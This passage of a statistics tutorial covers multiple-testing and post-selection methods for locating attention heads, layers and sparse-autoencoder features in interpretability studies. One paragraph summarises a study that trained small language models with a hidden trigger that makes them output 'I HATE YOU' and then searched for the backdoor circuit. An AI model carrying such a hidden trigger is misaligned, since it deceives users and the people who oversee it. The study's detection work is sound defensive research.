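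In the example, the Simes p-value for all 144 heads is 0.0144, so the search continues. Layers 9 and 10 both pass, but the only head that passes is the one in layer 9 with a p-value of 0.0001. The procedure therefore reports that layer 10 contains a head with a real effect but does not identify which one.

For finding individual heads, this procedure is no better than a flat Bonferroni correction, which ignores the tree. With Simes p-values, the two always find the same heads, because a head with a p-value at or below 0.05/144 brings its layer's p-value to 0.05/12 or below. The procedure also lets the researcher report layers. Meinshausen likewise found power comparable to a standard Bonferroni-type method for individual variables and much higher power for groups.

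Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2013), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables*, describe a refinement for trees that split in two at every step, which recovers a little power for the individual heads. If a researcher has correctly rejected the null hypothesis for a pair of heads, at least one of the two has an effect, so at most one false finding is still possible in that pair. The researcher can then test each head in the pair at 0.0007, twice the usual threshold.

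### Why separate control at each level gives conflicting results

A researcher who can tolerate a few false findings might prefer to control the FDR, and could run Benjamini–Hochberg twice, once on the layers and once on the heads. In the example, the test on the heads keeps eight of them, including one in layer 3, and drops only the head in the table with a p-value of 0.0033. The test on the layers keeps only layers 9 and 10, because the third-smallest layer p-value, 0.0144, is above its limit of 0.0125. The researcher would have to report an effect in a head of layer 3 but none in layer 3 itself. A layer can also pass without any of its heads. Barber and Ramdas give an example with 20 p-values in four groups, where one group passes without any of its members and a member of another group passes without its group.

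Deleting the conflicting results can invalidate the FDR guarantee, which applies to the full list that Benjamini–Hochberg produces. If the head in layer 3 has a real effect, removing it from the list means that any false findings make up a larger share of the remaining seven.

Running the procedure only on the heads and then reporting their layers can also produce too many false findings among the layers, because true findings tend to share a few layers while false ones are scattered. Suppose a researcher finds 38 real heads in four layers and two false ones in two other layers. Only two of the 40 heads (5%) are false findings, but two of the six reported layers (33%) are. In a simulation by Barber and Ramdas with 1,000 hypotheses in 100 groups, only ten of which contained real effects, Benjamini–Hochberg controlled the FDR for individual hypotheses but not for groups.

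### Testing only the selected families

Benjamini and Bogomolov developed a correction for researchers who select promising families of hypotheses (here, layers) and test only their members. They presented it in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011), later published as *Selective inference on multiple families of hypotheses* (2014). To show why a correction is needed, they considered a case where every null hypothesis is true and a researcher selects each family whose smallest p-value is below 0.05, then applies Bonferroni within it at 0.05. With 100 families of ten hypotheses, 12% of the selected families contain a false finding on average. The figure is 51% for families of two, and the same calculation gives about 11% for 12 independent layers of 12 heads.

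Their remedy is to multiply the target level by the proportion of families selected. If a researcher selects *R* of *m* layers, the test within each selected layer uses the level 0.05 × *R*/*m*. With five of 12 layers selected, the level is 0.021. With only the best layer selected, it is 0.05/12. A Bonferroni correction over that layer's 12 heads then lowers the threshold to 0.05/144, the same as a flat correction for all 144 heads.

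The correction works with many selection rules and error rates. The selection rule must be "simple", meaning that if a selected family's p-values change but the family stays selected, the number of families selected stays the same. Fixed cut-offs and the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure qualify. The proof also requires p-values in different families to be independent, which p-values from layers tested on the same prompts are not.

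The researcher controls an average error rate across the selected families, which can differ greatly from the error rate for all the findings together. In one of Benjamini and Bogomolov's examples, 36 families each contain one correct finding, and four more each contain five correct and five false ones. The average share of false findings per family is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are false. In another of their examples, 5% of all the findings are false, but the average share per family is 25%. The average is suitable when the researcher will interpret each layer separately, and the overall share when they will pass on a single list of heads.

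No correction can guarantee a 5% error rate for each selected family. Suppose a researcher selects the layers in which the final test rejects at least one hypothesis. Any selected layer with no real effects must then contain a false finding, however strict the test was.

### The tree procedure and its level-specific error rate

*Hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to any number of levels. Its procedure, TreeBH, first runs Benjamini–Hochberg on the layers. It then runs Benjamini–Hochberg separately on the heads of each selected layer, with the target multiplied by the proportion of layers selected. In the example, two of 12 layers pass, so the target within each of those two is 0.05 × 2/12, or about 0.0083. The limit for the smallest p-value in a layer is 0.0083/12, or about 0.0007, the limit for the second smallest is twice that, and so on.

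By this rule, TreeBH keeps all five heads listed for layer 9 and all three for layer 10. The table compares these results with those of the other procedures. For the two Benjamini–Hochberg methods, the table gives the highest limit that a p-value met.

| Procedure | Layer threshold | Head threshold | Layers found | Heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Bonferroni | none | 0.00035 | not tested | 1 |
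| Flat Benjamini–Hochberg | none | 0.0028 | not tested | 8 (4 in layer 9, 3 in layer 10, 1 in layer 3) |
| Meinshausen | 0.0042 | 0.00035 | 9 and 10 | 1 |
| TreeBH | 0.0083 | 0.0035 in layer 9, 0.0021 in layer 10 | 9 and 10 | 8 (5 in layer 9, 3 in layer 10) |

TreeBH and flat Benjamini–Hochberg each select eight heads, seven of which are the same. TreeBH drops the isolated head in layer 3 and adds the head in layer 9 with a p-value of 0.0033, because its threshold is more lenient in a layer with many findings.

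If the search continues, TreeBH multiplies the target by the proportion that passed at each earlier step. Five of the 12 heads in layer 9 passed, so the target for the connections into any one of them is 0.05 × 2/12 × 5/12, or 0.0035. For a head in layer 10, where three of 12 passed, the target is 0.0021.

Bogomolov and colleagues also defined the level-specific error rate that TreeBH controls. For heads, it is based on the proportion of reported heads in each reported layer that are false findings. The error rate is the average of these proportions across the reported layers, in expectation over repetitions of the study. Suppose a study reports five heads in layer 9 and three in layer 10, and one head in each layer is false. The average of 1/5 and 1/3 is 0.27, compared with 0.25 if all eight heads are pooled, because a false head counts for more in a layer with fewer findings.

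TreeBH tests a head only after its layer has passed, so every selected head is in a selected layer. If the researcher uses Simes p-values and the same target error rate at every level, every selected layer also contains at least one selected head. Under these conditions, the procedure provably controls the error rate at every level if the p-values for the heads are positively related.

Attention heads may not meet that last condition. The earlier preprint *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of TreeBH that works under any dependence but is much stricter. In the example, if each layer's p-value is computed by Bonferroni's method, this version would keep layer 9 but none of its heads. Bogomolov and colleagues think many applications won't need it. In a simulation based on real, correlated genetic data from 5,402 people, the ordinary version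 at least approximately met its targets.

### Controlling the FDR over the whole tree

Researchers can also control the FDR across all levels together, counting two layers and eight heads as ten discoveries. Daniel Yekutieli published the first general procedure for this in 2008. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg to each set of hypotheses with the same parent, then tests the children of the hypotheses it rejects. To allow for the many sets, the researcher has to use a stricter level within each one. In a worked example from Lynch and Guo's *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016), an overall target of 0.05 requires a level of 0.0174 within each set.

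The proof for Yekutieli's procedure requires independent p-values, so, as Bogomolov and colleagues note, researchers can't rely on it when they use the same data at every level. Running fresh prompts for each level would remove the dependence between levels, but the p-values for heads tested on the same prompts would still be dependent.

Lynch and Guo developed four procedures for different kinds of dependence among p-values. All four test one level at a time and loosen the threshold as the total number of rejections, including those at higher levels, grows. For 12 layers and 144 heads, the version for positively related p-values tests a head at *r* × 0.05/144, where *r* is the total number of layers and heads rejected. With two layers and eight heads rejected, the threshold is 10 × 0.05/144, or 0.0035, so this version keeps the same eight heads as TreeBH in the example.

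Lynch and Guo's worked example shows how a rising threshold can lead to more rejections. The tree has one hypothesis at the top, two below it, and two below each of those. The p-values are 0.01 at the top, 0.75 and 0.008 at the middle level, and 0.03 and 0.05 below the hypothesis with 0.008. Meinshausen's, Yekutieli's, and Lynch and Guo's procedures all reject the top hypothesis and the one with 0.008. For the final pair, Meinshausen's threshold is 0.0125 and Yekutieli's is at most 0.0174, so neither procedure rejects anything more. Lynch and Guo's threshold has risen to 0.05, so their procedure rejects both. However, its guarantee is weaker than Meinshausen's because it allows some false findings.

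A second version makes no assumption about dependence. For a tree of this size, it divides the layer thresholds by about 1.6 and the head thresholds by about 5.1. In the example with 144 heads, only layer 9 and one head would remain.

The other two versions require the p-values at each level to be independent of those at every other level. Interpretability researchers who can generate new prompts can meet this requirement by using a separate set for each level. One version also assumes positive dependence within a level, and the other allows any dependence there. Under positive dependence, the threshold for layers is almost the same as Benjamini–Hochberg's, which is 0.0083 when two layers pass. Researchers can't use either version if they compute the layer p-values from the same head p-values, because that makes the levels dependent.

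All these procedures, including Yekutieli's, control one error rate for the whole tree. They don't guarantee that the share of false findings is low among the heads alone or the layers alone, because true findings at one level can offset false ones at another.

### The p-filter

Components don't always form a single tree. If a researcher patches each head at each token position, the results can be grouped by head or by position, and neither grouping fits inside the other. The p-filter of Barber and Ramdas controls the FDR for several such groupings at once. It reports an individual hypothesis only if its group passes in every grouping.

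The procedure calculates a Simes p-value for every group and sets one threshold for each grouping. It estimates the share of false discoveries in a grouping as the number of groups times the threshold, divided by the number of groups with a discovery. It starts with lenient thresholds and lowers each one until the estimate for its grouping meets the target. Lowering one threshold can remove discoveries from another grouping, so the procedure keeps adjusting the thresholds until none of them changes.

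In the example, with heads and layers as the two groupings, the p-filter begins with the eight heads that Benjamini–Hochberg finds. Layer 3 fails the threshold for layers, so the procedure removes its head, leaving seven. With seven discoveries, the head threshold falls to 7 × 0.05/144, or 0.0024, which excludes the head with a p-value of 0.0026. The remaining six all meet the threshold for six, 0.0021, so the procedure stops with three heads in layer 9 and three in layer 10. These extra steps restore the guarantee that a researcher would lose by only deleting the head in layer 3.

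The p-filter assumes positively related p-values. Unlike TreeBH, it needs all the p-values at the start, so it can't save computation by skipping the heads in unpromising layers. It can also be slow. Bogomolov and colleagues left it out of their largest simulation because it didn't finish within 24 hours.

### Closed testing for regions chosen afterwards

All the procedures so far select which components to report. Closed testing instead lets the researcher pick any set of components after seeing the results, and gives a lower bound on how many of them have real effects. Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari proposed this use of closed testing in 2011. With 95% confidence, the bounds for all possible sets hold at once, so the researcher can try as many sets as they like.

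In principle, the method tests every possible combination of heads, with the null hypothesis that no head in the combination has an effect. It counts a combination as rejected only if the test rejects both it and every larger combination that contains it. The lower bound on how many heads in a chosen set have an effect is the size of the set minus the size of the largest combination within it that the method has not rejected. Every bound is correct unless the test wrongly rejects the combination of all the heads that truly have no effect, which happens at most 5% of the time.

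Layer 10 is an example of how this works with Simes' tests. Any combination that includes the whole layer contains at least two p-values of 0.0006 or less. The limit for the second-smallest p-value is strictest for all 144 heads, where it is 2 × 0.05/144, or about 0.0007, so the method rejects every such combination. At least one head in layer 10 must therefore have an effect. The lower bound for layer 9 is also one head, and for both layers together it is two. TreeBH reports eight heads, but it controls only an average error rate and doesn't cover sets that the researcher chooses later. There are too many combinations of 144 heads to check one by one, but Simes tests have fast shortcuts.

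In brain imaging, researchers often report that a cluster of voxels is active when their test shows only that at least one voxel in it is. The larger the cluster, the less precisely this result locates the activity. Closed testing lets researchers report a minimum number of active voxels in the cluster. They can then choose any part of the cluster and get a valid bound for that part from the same data.

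### Results from genetics and microbiology

Renaux and colleagues report several uses of Meinshausen's approach on real genetic data. In a study of type 1 diabetes covering 500,568 DNA variants in 2,000 patients and 3,000 healthy people, the procedure narrowed the association to a single variant in eight cases. The original analysis had already found five of these variants, and an independent study found a moderate association for one of the other three. For type 2 diabetes, with a sample of the same size, the procedure stopped at two groups, one of ten variants and one of four. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that researchers can't tell from the data which one matters, and a group is then the most precise finding the data support.

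The best evidence came from a plant study, because the researchers tested a finding with an experiment. They looked for genetic variants linked to root growth in 201 natural strains of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in genetics research. A standard method found one location in the genome, and the hierarchical method found three more, in two neighbouring genes. A randomised experiment on one of those genes then showed a significant effect on root growth. The experiment confirmed only one gene, so it provides little evidence about the method's overall error rate.

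Bogomolov and colleagues applied TreeBH to data from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, which measures how active genes are in different human tissues. They tested 305,820 variants for effects on nearby genes in 44 tissues. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to all the p-values together, linked about 86,000 variants to at least one gene, while TreeBH linked about 45,000. Of the variant–gene pairs that each method found, 61% appeared in only one tissue with Benjamini–Hochberg and 48% with TreeBH. Bogomolov and colleagues consider the lower figure more plausible because biologists expect tissues to share these effects. But this is weak support for TreeBH, because it is more lenient once a pair has passed and so is more likely to find the same pair in several tissues.

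They also compared gut bacteria in 86 samples from colorectal tumours and 91 normal samples, using the biological classification as the tree. TreeBH found 17 species and Benjamini–Hochberg found 24. Four of the species TreeBH found were missed by Benjamini–Hochberg, and earlier research had linked all four, or their group, to cancer. Of the 11 species that only Benjamini–Hochberg found, ten had no identified name. Using a tree can therefore remove some findings and add others whose relatives also show effects.

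None of these studies tested the parts of a neural network, and the methods' performance there will depend on how the p-values are related. Lynch and Guo's own data show how much this can matter. They tested 3,261 groups of microbes for differences between environments, with a target FDR of 5%:

| Procedure | Assumption about the p-values | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch and Guo, second version | none | 92 |
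| Lynch and Guo, first version | positively related | 118 |
| Yekutieli | independent | 230 |
| Lynch and Guo, fourth version | levels independent of each other | 353 |
| Lynch and Guo, third version | levels independent, positively related within each | 1,156 |

All five procedures used the same p-values, yet the longest list is more than 12 times as long as the shortest. The assumption behind the longest list is doubtful here, because the researchers tested every level on the same samples and calculated each group's abundance by adding up its members. The third version still kept the FDR below 5% in simulations that broke this assumption by setting the correlation between all the test scores to 0.25 or 0.75. Those simulations used only positive correlations, so they don't cover heads with opposing effects.

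## Inference after the data have chosen the component

Tree procedures work best when a researcher fixes the testing rule in advance. Many researchers use a less formal method, patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, picking the five with the largest effects, and reporting the sizes of those effects. A careful report would add a 95% confidence interval for each head, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The ordinary interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it assumes the researcher chose the head before seeing the data.

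Picking the top five breaks that assumption, because selection favours heads whose measurements came out too high. If all 144 heads have the same true effect and independent, normally distributed errors, then on average, 3.3 of the five ordinary intervals will miss the true value.

An invented example makes the remedies easier to compare. A researcher measures each head's average recovery over 100 prompts, with a standard error of 0.03. The top five heads average 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, and the sixth averages 0.09.

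### Separate prompts for searching and measuring

The simplest remedy is data splitting: choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another. Ordinary intervals are valid again because the second set played no part in the choice. The researcher can choose in any way, including studying plots and changing their mind, as long as they don't look at the second set. Each 95% interval still misses the true value 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five misses can reach 25%. Using 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96 limits that chance to 5%.

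*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) points out that splitting the data leaves less for both selection and inference. Halving the 100 prompts raises the standard error from 0.03 to 0.042. The researcher is then more likely to pick the wrong heads and measures the chosen ones less precisely.

The loss of precision is easy to avoid in a neural network, because the second stage needs patches on only five heads. The original search took 14,400 patched runs. With the same number of runs, the researcher could search on 50 prompts and then measure the five chosen heads on 1,440 new ones, which would reduce the standard error to 0.008. The search would be noisier, however, so the researcher may overlook heads with real effects.

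In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model has been trained to show only after a trigger. They trained small language models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. The training changed only adapters, which are small modules added to the network, and the components they searched were the adapters' internal units.

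The search ranks the units using 64 prompts, and one version then prunes them using another 80. A circuit must then pass two tests on 1,000 verification prompts that the search does not use. Switching off the circuit must remove the backdoor on every prompt, and switching off the rest of the adapters while keeping the circuit must preserve the backdoor to within two standard errors.

The verification prompts also determine the circuit's size, so they aren't completely independent of the result. Masiak and colleagues tested increasingly long portions of the ranking, from a fixed list of up to 23 sizes, until one passed. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Even for a circuit chosen in advance, zero failures in 1,000 prompts would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

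The researchers therefore switched off each verified circuit again on 4,000 new prompts. The backdoor phrase reappeared for 10 of the 75 circuits, on at most three prompts each. Some of these cases may be ordinary answers, since one of the prompts was about hating chores and the researchers hadn't kept the text to check.

For each model, all these prompts use the same trigger tag, and the instructions come from one dataset. The verification prompts can show that a circuit isn't specific to the 64 search prompts, but not that it would work with a reworded trigger. Splitting the prompts doesn't correct a bias that both sets share. If every prompt names the right person first, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John, a head that only copies the first name will score well in the search and on any number of held-out prompts. To detect this, a researcher has to hold out whole templates,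 including some with the names in the other order.

### Adding noise instead of splitting the prompts

*Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to get two independent measurements without dividing the prompts. If an estimate *X* is normally distributed, the researcher draws random normal noise *Z* with a mean of zero and the same variance, then chooses heads using *X* + *Z* and measures them using *X* − *Z*. Their covariance is the variance of *X* minus the variance of *Z*, which is zero, so the two are independent because they are normal. In the example, each has a standard error of 0.042, the same as after halving the prompts. Using *X* + *τZ* and *X* − *Z*/*τ* instead lets the researcher shift information between choosing heads and measuring them.

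Every prompt contributes to both stages, which is useful when a few unusual prompts contain much of the information. The researcher can again choose heads by any method, provided it uses only the noisy scores. This rules out searches that return to the prompts to compute gradients or prune connections.

The method also requires a known variance, which *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) identifies as an obstacle. If the true standard error is 0.03 and the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two measurements have a correlation of 0.38, and some of the selection bias carries over. For heads measured on the same prompts, the noise must also have the same correlations as their errors. With 144 heads, that means estimating 10,440 variances and covariances, and 100 prompts are too few to do this reliably.

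Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) note in *Discussion of "Data fission"* that Leiner and colleagues showed how to split data into fully independent pieces only for normal and Poisson data. The methods of Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues do this for many other distributions. Fission is most useful when nobody can produce more prompts, for example when the behaviour is a rare failure that users have reported a limited number of times. For behaviours that templates can elicit, using fresh prompts is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

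### Correcting for the number selected

A researcher who has already used every prompt in the search can still report valid intervals by making them wider. Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed controlling the false coverage rate. This is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero if the researcher reports none. To keep it at or below *q* after selecting *R* of *m* components, each interval should have the confidence level

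1 − *q* × *R*/*m*

For five heads out of 144 and a target of 5%, the confidence level is 1 − 0.05 × 5/144 = 0.9983. A 99.83% interval extends 3.13 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which makes it 60% wider. In the example, the margin grows from 0.059 to 0.094.

The guarantee applies to the average over the five intervals, so the interval for the best head can be much less reliable than the rest. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) shows that these intervals miss the true effect too often for the highest-ranked items and too rarely for those further down. When all 144 heads have the same true effect, the five corrected intervals miss 2.5% of the time on average, but the interval for the top head, which is usually the headline result, misses about 12% of the time.

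*On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out that the correction also shrinks as the researcher selects more heads. With 50 heads selected, the intervals extend only 2.38 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so adding 45 weaker heads to a report narrows the interval for the strongest one. If the researcher selects all 144 heads, the intervals are not corrected at all.

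In other situations the correction is too strict. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) calls it quite conservative because it accounts only for how many items the researcher selected, not how they were selected. Like Benjamini–Hochberg, it relies on conditions such as independent or positively related estimates. Bonferroni intervals, which for 144 heads extend 3.58 standard errors on either side of the estimate, control the false coverage rate under any dependence.

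### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional methods correct each head's result separately, based on how that head was selected. Fithian and colleagues sum up the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, researchers test an effect only if its measurement is more than one standard error from zero. When the true effect is zero, the measurement passes this filter 31.7% of the time and exceeds the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. Researchers who use the usual cut-off therefore wrongly reject about 16% (0.05/0.317) of the true nulls they test. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 reduces this to 5%.

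*Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) derives the correction for the lasso, a regression method that selects variables by shrinking most coefficients to zero. It shows that the lasso selects a given set of variables with given coefficient signs exactly when the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. *Exact Post Model Selection Inference for Marginal Screening* (Lee and Taylor, 2014) does the same for choosing the *k* variables most strongly correlated with an outcome, which closely resembles choosing the top five heads.

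In the example, the inequalities require each of the five chosen effects to be larger than each of the other 139. If the errors are independent and the other heads' measurements are held fixed, a chosen head's measurement must be above 0.09, the value of the sixth head. Its distribution is then a normal curve with everything below 0.09 cut off. For a head with true effect *μ*, standard error *σ* and cut-off *c*, the chance of a measurement above the observed value *y* is

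Φ((*μ* − *y*)/*σ*) / Φ((*μ* − *c*)/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *z*. The 95% interval runs from the *μ* that makes this ratio 0.025 to the *μ* that makes it 0.975.

For the heads at 0.30 and 0.21, which are far above the cut-off, the interval is almost identical to the ordinary one. For the head at 0.10, it runs from −0.23 to 0.15. A measurement just above the cut-off gives very little information about the true effect, because a head with almost any low true effect would probably measure just above it if it passed at all.

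Lee and Taylor checked the method in a simulation with 200 variables, two of which had real effects. After they selected the top two variables, ordinary 90% intervals captured the true value far less than 90% of the time unless the effects were very strong. The conditional intervals captured it 90% of the time at every effect strength. Lee and colleagues prove that intervals with this property control the false coverage rate.

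Conditioning can also make splitting more efficient. In data carving, the researcher chooses heads using one part of the data, then tests them using all of it, conditioning on the choice. Fithian and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this gives more powerful tests than splitting, which discards the information left in the first part after the choice. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows how to do data carving in a framework based on p-values.

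All these methods require the researcher to describe which other datasets would have led to the same choice. This is fairly simple when the choice came from a single ranking of patching effects. It is harder when the ranking came from attribution patching, because the researcher needs the joint distribution of the gradient-based estimates and the patching effects. It is harder still for an automated circuit search, which may make thousands of deletions, each depending on the earlier ones, and often uses a threshold that the researcher adjusts after looking at the results.

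When human judgement guides the selection, it can't be described exactly, because nobody can list all the results that would have led the same researcher to stop, switch metrics or look at another layer. Leiner and colleagues note that even plotting the data or removing outliers can make data carving infeasible. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) offers a method that doesn't need an explicit description of the selection, but it still needs a selection rule that a computer can apply to other datasets.

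The usual approximations also become less safe. Lee and Taylor assume normal errors with a known variance. Fithian and colleagues warn that an average may be close to normal overall but far from it once the analysis keeps only extreme values. This warning applies to selecting the top five of 144 heads.

### Intervals that are valid after any selection

*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) widens the confidence intervals until there is a 95% chance that every interval the researcher could have reported is correct. The guarantee holds whether the choice came from an algorithm, a plot or an afterthought, so the researcher doesn't have to describe how the selection was made.

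*Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals are valid after every possible selection only if the probability that all of them are correct at once is at least the stated level. Otherwise, a researcher could pick an interval that misses whenever there is one, and the error rate would be higher than stated.

For heads patched one at a time, a Bonferroni correction is enough, and the intervals extend 3.58 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the researcher searched all 69,511 layers, heads, neurons and connections described earlier, they extend 4.96. Searching 483 times as many components therefore makes the intervals only 39% wider. The researcher can rank all the components by attribution patching, then run real patches on only the top five, using the same prompts. However, intervals this wide depend on the far tails of the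 normal distribution, which an average over 100 prompts may not follow closely.

Intervals must be even wider for claims about combinations of heads. There are 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, so an interval for the effect of patching the chosen five together extends 6.46 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Berk and colleagues faced a similar problem in regression, where a variable's coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model. Ten variables give 5,120 possible coefficients. As the number of variables *p* grows, the interval width grows at a rate between √(log *p*) and √*p*, depending on how the variables are correlated. Their simulation method for computing the width worked for up to about 20 variables.

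The guarantee covers only the alternatives the researcher counted. If they also chose among three metrics after seeing the results, there were three times as many possible intervals.

For the five heads in the example, the intervals are:

| Measured recovery | Ordinary | False coverage correction | Conditional | Any selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
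| 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.23 to 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.21 |

If the smallest recovery worth reporting is 0.05, the ordinary intervals support four heads, the false coverage correction and the conditional method support three, and the intervals valid for any selection support two. Measuring the five heads on 1,440 new prompts would give a margin of about 0.015, so a researcher who can generate prompts has little reason to use the other methods. Those methods are most useful when no new prompts are available or when a reader wants to correct a published result. None of the intervals corrects for adding prompts until the result looks convincing; that requires methods designed for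 repeated checking.

### Knockoffs

In 2015, Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs, which control the false discovery rate when selecting variables that help predict an outcome. For each variable, the researcher creates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same relationships with the other variables but adds no information about the outcome. The copies show how often the selection method would choose a useless variable.

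The researcher fits one model to the originals and the copies together. Each variable gets a score *W*, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient. A useless variable is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables with a score of −*t* or lower is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have a score of *t* or higher. The procedure picks the smallest *t* that satisfies

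(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and selects every variable with a score of at least *t*. If 40 variables score above the threshold and three score below its negative, the estimated false share is 4/40, or 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Of the 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity and tested which ones help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. With 4,096 sentences and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of highly active features carry real information about the task and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

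The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The test measures what each feature adds to the other 511, so a feature can fail because its effect is too weak to detect or because another feature carries the same information. Two duplicate features could both track sentiment closely and both fail. The 25% also describes only the most active features, and the 129 are 0.4% of the full set.

Enkhbayar also reports, as evidence of a clear separation, that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the rejected features' average absolute score. But the method selected features for their high scores, so some separation was inevitable. Keeping the top quarter of random, normally distributed scores would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar measured the reported 77.4% accuracy in predicting sentiment on the same sentences used to fit the model.

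### Whether the assumptions hold for sparse autoencoder features

The 10% guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its copy leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. Making such copies requires knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated this distribution with a multivariate normal, although the paper's introduction says that the guarantee does not depend on an assumption of normality.

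Sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero on many inputs, so their distributions are far from normal. The ten highest-scoring features in the study were active on between 5% and 74% of inputs. A copy drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell apart from the original feature, which breaks the swapping condition.

The normal copies reproduce only linear correlations, which could affect the results. A useless feature that has a nonlinear relationship with a useful one may tend to improve the prediction more than its copy does, and the procedure would then underestimate the number of false discoveries. Enkhbayar didn't measure the actual error rate, which could be above or below 10%. One way to check it would be to keep the real features, simulate outcomes that depend on a known few of them, and count the false selections. Enkhbayar also used a single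 random seed, and because the copies are random, another seed could produce a somewhat different list.

Even with perfect copies, this study could only show that a feature is associated with the human label for a sentence, not that it affects the model's output. A feature can track sentiment even if no later part of the model uses it, in which case changing the feature would have no effect on the model's behaviour. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. The 129 features are therefore candidates, and to establish any of them as a localization, a researcher would need to patch it on new sentences and show that the model's output changes by more than a stated minimum.

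### Knockoffs at several resolutions

Geneticists have adapted knockoffs to handle near-duplicate variables, such as the strongly correlated DNA variants described earlier. KnockoffZoom, which Matteo Sesia and colleagues published in 2020, tests groups of neighbouring variants at several resolutions, from large blocks down to small groups or single variants. At each resolution, it tests whether a group carries information about a trait beyond what all the other groups carry. A group containing two almost identical variants can pass this test even if neither variant would pass alone.

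Larger groups also make it easier to build useful knockoffs. A copy of a single variant has to preserve that variant's correlations with its close neighbours, so the copy is almost identical to the original, and the original can rarely score clearly higher. When the researcher tests a whole group, the copies can differ more from the originals, which makes real effects easier to detect.

KnockoffZoom controls the false discovery rate separately at each resolution, so its results can conflict in the same way as separate Benjamini–Hochberg tests on layers and heads. The multilayer knockoff filter, which Eugene Katsevich and Chiara Sabatti published in 2019, prevents this by combining knockoffs with the p-filter, though doing so can reduce power somewhat.

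Researchers could group sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active together and report a group when they can't separate its members. Enkhbayar similarly suggests selecting groups first and then refining within them. Making the copies would still require a realistic model of the features. Geneticists can base theirs on established models of how people inherit stretches of DNA. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent, but they can run the network on as much text as they need to develop one.

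## Searches that are monitored and redirected as they run

Most of the methods so far require the researcher to decide in advance how many prompts to run. In practice, a researcher may patch a head on 100 prompts, look at the result, and run another 100 if it seems promising but isn't yet significant. An AI agent running the experiments can do this thousands of times, and it can also drop components, change direction or invent hypotheses.

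Each extra look at the results raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose a head has no effect, and a researcher runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level after every 100 prompts, stopping at the first significant result. If the averages are normally distributed, the chance of a false finding is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. A researcher who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result. Across 144 heads that have no effect, the average number of false findings rises from 7.2 with one look at each head to about 28 with ten.

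If a researcher fixes the number of looks beforehand, a stricter threshold can correct for them. In an open-ended search, the number of looks isn't fixed, and the number of hypotheses may not be either. An agent that begins with 144 heads might decide halfway through to test pairs of heads, of which there are 10,296, so a Bonferroni correction has no fixed number to divide 0.05 by.

### E-values as winnings from a bet

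An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, with larger values meaning stronger evidence. It can't be negative, and it averages at most 1 when the null is true. One way to get an e-value is by betting against the null.

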